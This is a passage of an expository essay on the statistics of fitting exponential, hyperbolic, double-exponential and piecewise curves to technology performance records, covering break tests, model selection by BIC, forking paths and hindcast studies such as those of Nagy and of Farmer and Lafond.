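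The records come from a database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. It covers three tasks: storing information (from punch cards to optical disks), sending it (from single cables to optical ones) and processing it (from mechanical calculators to supercomputers). Each task has one record of raw performance and one of performance per dollar, in 2004 prices. Koh and Magee had fitted plain exponentials to these records.

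For their correlated errors, Nagy and colleagues used this formula, where t and t′ are two dates:

covariance = σ² exp(−|t − t′| / ρ)

Here σ is the typical size of an error and ρ sets how long errors persist. If ρ is ten years, the correlation is 0.61 between errors five years apart and 0.14 between errors 20 years apart. Every curve needs these two constants as well as its own.

| Curve | Constants, including σ and ρ | Result |
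|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six records |
| Hyperbola | 5 | The standard of comparison for the next two rows |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbola in four records |
| Continuous two-piece exponential | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five records |

In every record, the hyperbola's λ was negative and statistically significantly different from zero, the value it would have for an exponential. The two-piece curve also fit every record better than the exponential did, in a test that allowed for its two extra constants.

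### What the scores can rank

A curve with more constants almost always fits better, so information criteria charge a penalty for each one. With p constants, n data points and a likelihood L, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data, the two common scores are

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Lower scores are better under both AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion). In a record of 30 points, an extra constant adds 2 to a curve's AIC and 3.4 to its BIC. If the errors are independent, the two-piece curve's typical error would have to be about 5.5% smaller than the hyperbola's to offset the BIC penalty. Nagy and colleagues got similar results from both scores and preferred BIC for its larger penalty.

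The two-piece curve lost to the hyperbola on only one of the six records, raw bandwidth, but Nagy and colleagues judged the differences in score "much too small to reach any definitive conclusions". The number of wins is also weak evidence. If each comparison were a coin toss, a given curve would have an 11% chance of winning at least five of the six and a 34% chance of winning at least four. The records are not independent either, because the raw and per-dollar versions of a task cover the same kinds of machine.

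A BIC difference translates roughly into odds of exp(difference/2), so a difference of 2 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 and a difference of 10 gives 148 to 1. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), an analysis of temperatures in central England, points out that these odds assume all the models were equally plausible beforehand. The odds also compare only the listed models, so they don't account for the possibility that the true model is missing.

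The choice of which curves to compare matters a great deal in practice. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) fitted several curves to the United Kingdom's GDP. A single exponential had a BIC of 28 (lower is better), two segments scored −882, four scored −996 and five scored −984. These scores show that growth was not constant. They can't show whether the growth rate changed at a few dates or rose gradually, because the only smooth curves compared were an exponential and a logistic, and neither allows the growth rate to rise.

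### The missing candidate

By contrast, Nagy and colleagues' list included two smoothly accelerating curves but no curve with a jump in level, because the segments of the two-piece exponential had to meet.

In the invented record from the previous section, performance grows by 4.7% a year for a century, apart from a tenfold jump in year 80. The continuous two-piece curve that fits best by least squares has its break in about year 70, a decade before the jump. Its growth rate is 4.7% a year before the break and 16% a year after it, although the real rate never changed. The curve still accounts for 97% of the variance in log performance, but when extrapolated to year 150 it is about 360 times too high. A straight line with one step would fit perfectly, but a comparison of scores can favour it only if it is among the curves fitted.

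Nagy and colleagues' curve also had only one break. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for computing, describes a century of computing performance per dollar as three growth curves, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and one year after that. A curve with one break has to merge two of these phases, so if the three-phase description is right, the comparison understates how well separate phases can fit.

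Correlated errors can also hide a jump. Suppose each new record carries forward the previous error and adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural logarithmic scale, or about 35%. One of 25 such changes also contains a threefold jump, which is 3.7 standard deviations. But the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, and the jump raises that estimate from 0.30 to 0.37, so the jump appears to be 3.0 standard deviations. The chance of at least one random change that large among 25 is about 8%, whereas it would be 0.6% if the analyst knew the true standard deviation.

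Climate researchers face the same ambiguity. *Changepoint Detection* found that a model with several shifts in trend and uncorrelated errors fitted the English temperatures better than one with errors whose correlation fades very slowly. Technology records are usually much shorter, so an analyst has less evidence to work with.

Statisticians have only recently developed a formal test for whether a break is a kink or a jump. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, knew of no solution to the problem and assumed that the two segments met. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) later developed a test for threshold models, in which a relationship changes once some variable passes a certain value. They also found that if the analyst doesn't know whether the change is a kink or a jump, the guaranteed precision of the estimated threshold improves only with the cube root of the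 sample size. Halving the error could therefore take eight times as much data, which a historian of technology can rarely get.

### Tests for a break

The oldest standard test is the Chow test, by the economist Gregory Chow, which requires a date chosen in advance. Its statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line fitted to the whole record, and S₂ is the sum around separate lines fitted before and after the date. The number of constants that may change, k, is two for a straight line, and the total number of constants in the two-line model, m, is four. Because the two lines need not meet, the test can detect a jump in level as well as a change in slope. If there is no break and the sample is large, k × F follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value.

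That p-value is wrong if the analyst first searched for the most promising date. If the growth rate never changes, every break date gives the same straight line, so the search picks whichever date best fits the noise. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the highest test statistic tends to be when there is no break. The table uses the corrected thresholds from Andrews (2003), a short note on that paper, for a search over the middle 70% of a record.

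| Constants that may change | 5% threshold, date fixed in advance | 5% threshold after a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 |

Even these thresholds can be too low for short records. The lecture *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) tests a forecasting equation for American GDP from 1960 to 2011, in which seven constants may change. The highest test statistic is 27. Its p-value would be about 0.0003 if the date had been fixed in advance, and it is 0.008 under Andrews's distribution. Hansen then used a bootstrap, simulating data without a break and repeating the search on each simulated dataset. This gave a p-value of 0.106, too high to be convincing evidence of a break. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) also reports that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent.

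The date of a break can be just as uncertain. The best-fitting break in Hansen's GDP equation is in the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small breaks, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best-fitting date.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for records that may contain several breaks. The analyst can either estimate all the break dates together or find the strongest break, split the record there and test each part for further breaks. Estimating three dates together by trying every combination would take a number of regressions that grows with the cube of the record's length. Bai and Perron's algorithm needs a number that grows only with the square, however many breaks there are.

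These tests are worst at finding recent breaks, which are the ones forecasters care about most. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of a record from the candidate break dates, because estimates from so few points are misleading. In a century of data, that rules out the most recent 15 years.

### Whether the search affects the six p-values

Nagy and colleagues chose the break date by maximum likelihood to avoid relying on human judgement. They compared the two-piece curve with the exponential in a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic is twice the difference in ln L. They counted the new slope and the break date as two extra constants but described no adjustment for having searched for the best break date, so their p-values for the two-piece curve are probably too small.

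Hansen's 2015 paper gives a sense of the error because it uses the same kind of curve, two straight segments that meet. Hansen fitted it to 218 years of American data on government debt and economic growth, and the best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8% of GDP. The test statistic was 5.66, which has a p-value of about 0.06 under a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. In simulated data without a kink, the search produced a statistic at least that large 15% of the time.

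For technology records, how far the ordinary p-value falls below the true one depends on how long errors around the trend persist. If the errors are independent and the points are evenly spaced, curves with neighbouring break dates are so alike that searching for the best date gains little. In a calculation for the middle 70% of a long record, the true p-value is at most about a quarter above the ordinary one. At the other extreme, errors never fade, and log performance is a random walk around its trend. A kink in the trend is then a single change in average yearly growth, so Andrews's threshold for one constant applies. A statistic of 8.68 has a true p-value of 5%, but the ordinary test gives 1.3%. A statistic of 12.16 has a true p-value of 1%, but the ordinary test gives 0.23%.

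An ordinary p-value of 0.03 from such a test would therefore be unreliable, but one of 0.0001 would probably still be significant after the correction. The error is larger when the record is short or the search extends closer to its ends.

The test that rejects the exponential in favor of the hyperbola doesn't have this problem, because the constant λ keeps its meaning when growth is exponential and there is no date to search for. The case against a plain exponential is therefore stronger than it would be if it rested only on the p-values for the two-piece curve.

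### Why a failed straight line doesn't establish a break

A test for a break compares a straight line with a broken one. If the record follows a smooth curve, the broken line will usually fit better, and the test will reject the straight line even though no break occurred.

Smooth acceleration and a single break in slope can fit the same data almost equally well. When log performance follows a parabola and is measured at many evenly spaced dates with independent errors, a straight line misses the curvature. Adding one kink at the midpoint removes 15/16 (about 94%) of the squared error this causes, so only the remaining 1/16 can distinguish smooth acceleration from a slope break.

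If the parabola beats the straight line by 32 in the likelihood-ratio statistic (a p-value of roughly one in a hundred million for one extra constant), its expected lead over the kinked line is only about 2, before any penalty for extra constants. Very strong evidence against the straight line may therefore be almost no help in choosing between the parabola and the kinked line. If the errors follow a random walk instead, the kink recovers 75% of what the straight line missed. The two alternatives then overlap less, but the noise also makes the acceleration harder to detect.

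A jump in level can also make the straight line fit worse than the double exponential. In the invented record with the tenfold jump, growth is 4.7% a year both before and after the jump, yet the double exponential leaves less than half the straight line's squared error. Rejecting the exponential therefore doesn't prove that the growth rate changed. This applies to the six technology records as well, since a jump late in a record can push the estimate of λ below zero.

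### Simulating both histories

A fairer comparison tests the scoring method before relying on its results. The analyst generates artificial records from each rival history and counts how often the method identifies the history that produced them.

1. Fit the smooth curve and the jump model to the real record, and estimate the size and persistence of the errors around each.
2. Generate a thousand or more artificial records from the fitted smooth curve, with the same dates and the same kind of errors as the real data. Do the same with the jump model. If the real data are a record series, simulate individual machines and keep only the records.
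3. Fit both models to every artificial record, and search for the jump date afresh each time.
4. Calculate the difference in BIC for each artificial record, and count how often the lower score belongs to the model that generated the data.
5. Compare the real record's difference in BIC with the two sets of simulated differences.

Without a fresh search for the jump date in each simulated series, the simulation leaves out the advantage that the jump model gains from choosing that date. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) fits a continuous two-piece trend to temperatures since 1970 and repeats the full procedure in its bootstrap, with correlated errors. The best break is close to 2014 in every dataset.

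In a 2015 paper, Hansen ran a simpler version, with a straight line and a kinked line as the rivals. The test was set to give false alarms 10% of the time, and it reported a kink in 10.6% of the simulated datasets that had none. When there was a kink, how often the test detected it depended on the kink's size.

| Change in slope at the kink | How often the test found it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14% |
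| 0.04 | 24% |
| 0.08 | 54% |
| 0.12 | 85% |
| 0.16 | 98% |

Hansen estimated a change in slope of 0.10 from the real data, and the test would detect a change of that size only about 70% of the time. Its failure to find a significant kink was therefore weak evidence that there was none. An analyst of technology records should likewise simulate jumps of several sizes, since a method that reliably finds a tenfold jump may miss a twofold one.

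A rough calculation can use two histories from the previous section, the invented record with the tenfold jump and the double exponential drawn through it, and compare each with the closest curve the rival model can produce. The typical gap between a history and its rival curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale, g, is 0.18 when the jump is real and 0.095 when the smooth curve is real. With n evenly spaced points and independent errors of size σ, the chance that the data lie closer to the true curve is Φ(g√n / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

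| Points in the century | Typical error | Right when there was a jump | Right when growth was smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 77% |
| 20 | Factor of 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 10 | Factor of 3 | 73% | 62% |

With ten points and errors as large as those in the early computing data, the comparison correctly identifies smooth growth only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Smooth growth is harder to identify than growth with a jump because a line with a jump can match it closely. For example, growth of 6% a year with a 2.5-fold jump in about year 80 stays close to the double exponential throughout the century.

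These figures compare fixed curves. A full simulation would also refit both models to each noisy record, which would help the jump model more because its jump date can be adjusted to fit the noise. BIC's penalty offsets some of that advantage, but it counts the date as one ordinary constant. In Hansen's debt example, 10% of simulated records without a kink produced a statistic above 7.1. The BIC penalty for two extra constants in a record of 30 points is 6.8. If Hansen's threshold applied to such a record, selection by BIC would favor a nonexistent kink more than 10% of the time.

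The simulations also help the forecaster interpret the score from the real data. Suppose the jump model beats the smooth curve by 3 points of BIC. If that margin occurs in 40% of the records simulated with a jump and 2% of those simulated without one, the result favours a jump by 20 to 1. If the percentages are 40% and 30%, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1, and the forecaster should keep both curves. If the margin is rare in both sets, that suggests neither model describes the record. Nagy and colleagues reported no such simulation, so we can't tell from their scores how often the method would have identified the right curve in records like theirs.

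## Choosing the curve after seeing the data

BIC penalizes a curve for each constant it contains, but does not account for decisions made before the fit, such as which measure to use, where the record starts, which points to keep and which curves to try. Analysts usually make these decisions after looking at the data, and each one can make the fit look better than it should, even if nobody intends it.

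In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) compare four ways of running a test. In the table, y is the data, T is the test and φ stands for the choices behind the test.

| Procedure | Notation | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Single test | T(y) | Runs a test that leaves no choices open |
| Preregistered choice | T(y; φ) | Chooses one analysis before seeing the data |
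| Forking paths | T(y; φ(y)) | Runs one analysis, but would have run another if the data had looked different |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Runs many analyses and reports the best |

Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Researchers criticized for running multiple tests often reply that they ran only one, which Gelman and Loken accept but don't think answers the criticism. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men or only among women would fit the theory, so the researcher has many chances to find support while running a single test.

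The same thing can happen with a growth record in which log performance follows a straight line with random errors. The analyst might test for acceleration because the last points happen to bend upward, or for a jump because the middle points happen to step up. With five such patterns, each with an independent 5% false-alarm rate, an analyst who always tests the most striking one will find a significant result 23% of the time. Real patterns overlap, so the true rate would be lower, but still well above 5%.

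### Choices behind the computing record

The investor Steve Jurvetson has extended Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar several times, and the updates show how many choices go into such a chart. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) shows only the frontier, which leaves out thousands of machines, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. Its last point is a prediction for 2026. For *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), Jurvetson first left out Google's AI chips because Google did not publish their cost, then added them at readers' request, using performance estimates that turned out to be slightly too high.

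A chart can look smooth even when its points are misplaced, as happened in an earlier version of Jurvetson's chart. In the comments on *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), a reader pointed out that a machine from 2008 appeared at about 2004. Jurvetson had enlarged the chart on a slide, and its parts had not stretched equally. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a four-year shift is a 16-fold error. Squeezing a smooth curve sideways leaves it smooth, so readers could not detect the error from the curve's shape alone.

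Error checking can also favour the expected curve. In AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, the researchers describe looking for mistakes when their calculations gave unbelievable results. They warn that the remaining errors probably favour believable results, and they know of no good remedy beyond more checking.

The choice of measure can change which family of curves fits the data. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plots the Elo ratings of chess programs, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The nearly linear rise in Elo is therefore a roughly exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

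### Picking segments

Splitting a record into phases involves as much choice as drawing one curve through it. Jurvetson warns in the 2021 update that a linear chart makes it look as if something changed recently, and that this impression is misleading for "any given year". If performance doubles every year, 99.9% of the total rise always comes in the last ten years. A chart ending in 2010 therefore seems to take off after 2000, and one ending in 2020 seems to take off after 2010.

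A logarithmic axis removes this illusion, but an analyst can still push the forecast up or down by choosing which years to fit. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives several growth rates from a 2001 version of Nordhaus's data. Performance improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940, by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 80% a year from 1980. Over 20 years, these rates would give gains of 6,400-fold, less than 200-fold and about 130,000-fold.

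Analysts also describe the same record with different curve families. Jurvetson's 2021 update calls the computing record a double exponential. It also says that the doubling time shortened from two years to one for the most recent 35 years, which is a piecewise exponential. Elsewhere it says that general capabilities such as computation tend to follow "a pure exponential". These descriptions lead to different forecasts, though all look reasonable beside the same chart. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* reports an analysis of a related measure, transistor density, that finds six separate waves of growth, with only linear progress in the latest decade.

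### A double exponential fitted by eye

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, based a forecast on the warning about segments. It argued that recent estimates, with doubling times of two to three years, cover only the era of graphics processors and so measure one technology as its S-curve flattens. A double exponential fitted to the whole record since 1900 gave a doubling time of 0.93 years. The post used this curve to forecast a gain of about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold from an ordinary exponential.

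The complaint about short windows is fair, but a long window lets adding machines from the 1900s influence the estimated growth rate of AI chips in 2023. The author also admitted in the comments that the equation was an "eyeballed" fit to Kurzweil's own curve, so the 0.93-year figure reflects almost no data from machines built since Kurzweil drew that curve. Even if the curve kept accelerating at the rate in Kurzweil's formula, the gain over seven years would be about 230-fold, not 1,000-fold.

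The post added one new machine to the chart, an AMD graphics card that delivered about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, and described the trend as essentially unbroken. Like the AI chips of 2025, the card fell short of Kurzweil's formula by a factor of more than 100. Such a miss is easy to overlook on a chart that covers many powers of ten, and each tick on Jurvetson's version is a factor of 100.

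One commenter asked whether the author had a theoretical reason for using a double exponential and whether the fit allowed for physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The author replied that the forecast was mainly economic, because chips can become cheaper without becoming faster, and later added that an exponential fall in price combined with exponential technical progress easily produces superexponential growth. But if speed grows as exp(at) and price falls as exp(−bt), speed per dollar grows as exp((a + b)t), which is an ordinary exponential. The argument works only if one of the rates rises over time. The author thought this likely for the economic part but gave no evidence.

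The discussion also showed how easily an analyst can move a disappointing point back towards the curve. The author listed Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that its specialised units could perform 661 trillion at 8-bit precision, eight times as many. Another commenter proposed using manufacturing cost instead of selling price, because Nvidia's profit margins were so high. That would raise performance per dollar about tenfold, to the top of the predicted band. Each of these measures is defensible, but an analyst who switches to one only when the usual measure falls short will confirm almost any curve. A former chip designer in the same discussion saw a slowdown instead, because successive hundredfold gains had taken six, nine and then eleven years.

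### Eight centuries of small arms

In one study, the choice of curve changed the data. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, examined more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. They found no regular trend in single measures such as projectile energy. They list energies of about 110 joules for a longbow of 1180, 3,350 for a Brown Bess musket of 1722, and 1,660 for an M27 assault rifle of 2008.

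They therefore combined four properties into one score:

score = k · V² · D^a · M^b · R^c

V is the projectile's speed as it leaves the weapon, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the maximum rate of fire. The exponents a, b and c act as weights. Kott and colleagues estimated these weights together with the curve that the score follows over time, once for each of five curve families. This extends a 1973 study of jet engines, which had allowed only exponential growth.

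| Curve | BIC | R² | Average hindcast error | Weight on rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −303 | 0.942 | 0.133 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | −326 | 0.955 | 0.112 | 0.39 |
| Cubic in the logarithm | −315 | 0.950 | 0.179 | 0.92 |
| Double exponential | −318 | 0.955 | 0.114 | 0.37 |
| Piecewise exponential, break in 1832 | −334 | 0.961 | 0.153 | 0.65 |

The piecewise exponential has the best BIC and the best R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. Kott and colleagues nevertheless preferred the quadratic. They first dropped the exponential because it gave almost no weight to rate of fire, which armies had tried hard to increase. They then judged the quadratic best overall on simplicity, BIC, R² and error in hindcasts, which are forecasts of past events made only from still earlier data.

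Choosing the quadratic is defensible, since it is simpler than the piecewise curve and forecast better. But Kott and colleagues give no rule, set in advance, for what to do when the criteria disagree. If the piecewise curve had also had the lowest forecast error, they could just as reasonably have chosen a history with a break. This is a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense, although Kott and colleagues published the scores for all the curves they tested.

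The 1832 break date is less of a problem, because it came from John Lienhard's 1979 study of technology in general. Kott and colleagues found it plausible for small arms because the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun date from around then. If they had searched for the best date, the standard BIC penalty for one more constant would have cut the piecewise curve's lead over the quadratic from 8 points to about 3.

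Even the lead of 8 is hard to interpret, because BIC compares explanations of the same data, and here each curve has its own set of weights and therefore its own data. If the data were the same, a lead of 8 would normally mean odds of about 55 to 1. The next table shows how much small arms improved in two periods, calculated from the published weights.

| Curve assumed in choosing the weights | Longbow (1180) to Brown Bess (1722) | Brown Bess to M27 (2008) |
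|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52-fold | 57-fold |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 38-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Cubic in the logarithm | 29-fold | 36,000-fold |
| Double exponential | 41-fold | 740-fold |
| Piecewise exponential | 46-fold | 1,800-fold |

The weapons are the same in every row, but the weights depend on the assumed curve, so later progress looks modest if we assume steady growth and enormous if we assume strong acceleration. This dependence also explains why all five values of R² are above 0.94. Chance alone would not produce such high values, since four random properties would account for only about 3% of the variation in the dates of 120 weapons. Small arms clearly did improve, but the high R² is little evidence of which curve they followed.

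For the same reason, this kind of score can't show whether a jump occurred. A sudden hundredfold rise in the rate of fire would raise the score by 10% with the exponential's weights, sixfold with the quadratic's and 69-fold with the cubic's. Someone would have to set the weights using other evidence, such as battlefield trials, before measuring the jump.

### What a forecaster in 1800 could have known

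Hindcasts seem to guard against choosing a curve just because it suits the known data, since such a curve should forecast badly. Kott and colleagues averaged the errors of three tests. Two used weights fitted to the weapons available in 1800, with one forecasting up to 1900 and the other up to 2015. The third started in 1900 and also ran to 2015. The first two tests both include forecasts of nineteenth-century weapons made from 1800, so the average counts those forecasts more heavily.

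The quadratic's error of 0.112 almost certainly refers to the logarithm of the score. The scores of the eight weapons listed in the paper differ from the fitted quadratic by factors of 1.6 to 3.5, so the typical error in the score itself can't be 11%. When the base-10 logarithm of the score is 5, an 11% error in the logarithm changes the score by a factor of about 3.6. The double exponential's error is 0.114, which is far too close to the quadratic's to justify choosing one curve over the other.

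A forecaster in 1800 could not have known about a break in 1832. Without data from after the break, the piecewise curve has no second slope, so the forecaster would have extended the first one, which gives the exponential. The two curves would then have the same errors in both tests from 1800. The whole difference between their averages would come from the test that starts in 1900, where the piecewise curve's error must have been 0.06 higher. If the second slope was instead taken from later data, the test is no longer a forecast from 1800.

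The choice of properties also benefits from hindsight. Among the listed weapons, the longbow and the Brown Bess musket both had an effective range of 75 metres, and the longbow shot five arrows a minute while the musket fired three balls. A forecaster in 1800 could see that projectiles had become much faster, but had little reason to expect that range and rate of fire would drive later progress. The forecaster would also have needed to think of the right curves, including the double exponential, which Kott and colleagues took from Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

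Hindsight also affects the forecast for 2050. The quadratic predicts a base-10 logarithm of 6.97 for that year, about 0.8 above the best weapon in the data, at 6.18. But the curve passed 6.18 in 1991, so every later weapon in the dataset lies below it. By 2018 the curve had reached 6.53, so more than two-fifths of the predicted gain would only bring weapons up to the curve's 2018 level.

Kott and colleagues then checked whether known research could deliver a gain of 0.80, and their estimates of likely improvements added up to 0.78. The largest part came from assuming that computer-aided aiming would extend effective range by 70%. Anything from 50% to 100% was plausible, and those two figures give totals of 0.65 and 0.95. Known research could therefore plausibly deliver the forecast gain, but the close match between 0.78 and 0.80 depends on the choice of 70%.

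### Flexible curves on either side of a jump

Economists must also choose a curve when they measure a jump at a known threshold. In a regression discontinuity design, they might compare students just above and just below the exam mark that earns a scholarship. They fit one curve on each side of the mark and treat the gap between the curves at the mark as the scholarship's effect. This gap corresponds to the level jump at a break date in a technology record.

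Many researchers used to fit cubic or higher-degree polynomials to all the data on each side of the threshold. Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, identified three problems with this: the estimates are noisy, they change with the degree of the polynomial, and the confidence intervals are unreliable. They recommended fitting straight lines or quadratics only to data near the threshold.

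The noise comes from the position of the threshold at the end of each curve, where a flexible curve is least stable. With n evenly spaced points and independent errors of size σ, the standard error at the end of a polynomial of degree p is approximately

σ(p + 1) / √n

A fifth-degree polynomial is three times as uncertain at the threshold as a straight line fitted to the same points. An analyst who tries several degrees will get a wide range of jump sizes and can easily find a reason to prefer one.

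Simple local fits don't fully solve the problem. Albada (2025), in a comment on the 2019 paper, showed that local straight lines and quadratics can also produce significant effects where none exist. Gelman and Imbens (2025) agreed and added that researchers should remember these designs rest on observational data.

The comparison with technology records is only partial. A double exponential has three constants and is much less flexible than a fifth-degree polynomial, so noise is a smaller concern. The result still depends on the form of the curve, as changing the exponent for warships shows. The economists' experience supports using a simple trend close to a suspected jump, as AI Impacts does, but it does not justify trusting the result merely because the trend is simple.

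### Preregistration, full reporting and averaging

The most direct remedy is preregistration, which means choosing the analysis and publishing the plan before seeing the data. For a growth record, the plan should name the measure, the start date, the rule for including points and the candidate curves, including at least one that allows a level jump. It also needs a rule for when the criteria disagree, which the small-arms study lacked.

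Preregistration works poorly for well-known records such as computing per dollar, because anyone who might write the plan already knows roughly what the chart looks like. It works better for future data and for technologies whose histories nobody has compiled yet. Even then, it can't make up for a bad list of candidate curves. If the plan omits the shape the history actually took, the analyst should still investigate that shape, but should present the result as a new hypothesis.

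When analysts already know the data, they can report every reasonable combination of choices instead of one. Three measures, four start dates, two rules for including points and five curves give 120 fits. If a jump appears in nearly all of them, the choice of method probably did not create it, and readers can also see whether it appears only with one start date. For the small arms, a fuller report would include all 25 fits of the five curves to the five scores, to show whether any curve does well with weights that were not fitted to suit it.

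However, the share of fits that agree is not a probability, because many of the combinations use nearly the same data and the analyst still decides which ones count as reasonable. Four of the five small-arms curves were superexponential, so saying that 80% of the models showed a rising growth rate would describe only the choice of candidate curves.

Forecasters can also average over curves instead of choosing one. A common method gives each curve a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). For the small-arms scores, the piecewise exponential gets about 98% of the weight and the quadratic gets nearly all the rest, if we ignore the problem that each curve has its own data. This is hardly different from picking the piecewise curve, which had the second-worst hindcast error. Weights based on hindcast errors would be much more even, so forecasters should also choose the weighting method in advance.

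Averaging forecasts can also hide the disagreement that matters most. If a forecaster gives equal weight to the forum post's tenfold and 1,000-fold forecasts for 2030, the ordinary average is 505-fold and the average on a logarithmic scale is 100-fold, but neither curve predicts either number. A hyperbola close enough to its singularity would dominate the ordinary average however little weight it had. The forecaster would give more information by keeping the forecasts separate, each with its own probability, and saying which future measurements would favour one over the other.

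## Testing curves on data they have not seen

Future measurements can take decades to arrive, so forecasters often test curves on the past instead. In a rolling hindcast, an analyst repeats the same four steps many times:

1. Pick a past date and set aside all later data.
2. Fit the curve to the earlier data.
3. Forecast each later year in the record and score the errors.
4. Move the date forward by a year and start again.

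A close fit to old noise doesn't help a curve in this test, because the new noise is different. A 30-year record, with at least six years of data behind each forecast, allows 300 forecasts, but they are far from independent. A single jump between years 14 and 15 would spoil all 144 forecasts made before the jump for dates after it.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 62 technologies, with yearly records between 10 and 39 years long. They compared six formulas from earlier research. The two most successful were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost depends on x, the total number of units produced so far:

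Moore's law: cost = A exp(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another formula, which used both total and annual production, did worse at long horizons, probably because of its extra constant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the same reason for not fitting more complicated curves to METR's data. The data cover only 12 leading models, and a double exponential can match anything an exponential can.

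The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecasting horizon. If the square root started at 0.20, it would reach 0.45 after ten years and 0.70 after twenty, so the logarithmic error would grow from 0.04 to about 0.20 and then 0.49.

The two leading laws, Wright's and Moore's, are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If production is x = exp(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Their predictions differ when production growth changes. If it suddenly speeds up, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

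Nagy and colleagues found a strong tendency towards constant growth rates. They also warned, citing their 2011 work on information technology, that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short periods. None of the six formulas they tested was a double exponential or a hyperbola, so the study shows that assuming constant growth rates gives fairly good forecasts, but it does not show whether assuming accelerating ones would give better forecasts.

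### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated progress as a random walk with drift. With y as the logarithm of cost, their basic model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a trend-line model, a bad year has no effect on later years. In a random walk, each shock permanently shifts the level from which later progress continues.

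The forecast starts at the latest data point and extends the average change over the previous m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. With five years of past changes, the typical error is about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. For solar modules K is 0.15, so the typical error after twenty years would be about a factor of 4.5.

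Farmer and Lafond tested this model on 53 technologies. Using a five-year window, they made 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. Letting part of each shock carry over into the next year, with a coefficient of 0.63, removed most of this difference.

The hindcasts also provide some evidence against acceleration. Errors fell as the window of past data lengthened from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they should if growth rates are constant. If growth rates had drifted upwards, old data would have been misleading and a short window might have forecast best. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, whereas accelerating technologies should improve faster than forecasts based on their past growth. However, few of the records are long enough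 to test this.

These results count against rapid acceleration in most technologies, but slow acceleration would be hard to detect. If a technology has a growth rate of 0.10 that rises by 1.2% a year, as in Kurzweil's formula, after 20 years it would be 38% better than a forecast based on the five years of growth before the forecast was made. Under Farmer and Lafond's model, the typical random error over that period is about a factor of 3.5.

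The choice of technologies also favoured constant trends. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites this work as evidence that technologies improve at constant rates over the long term, and that the S-curves visible in short records do not last. Farmer and Lafond more cautiously note that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

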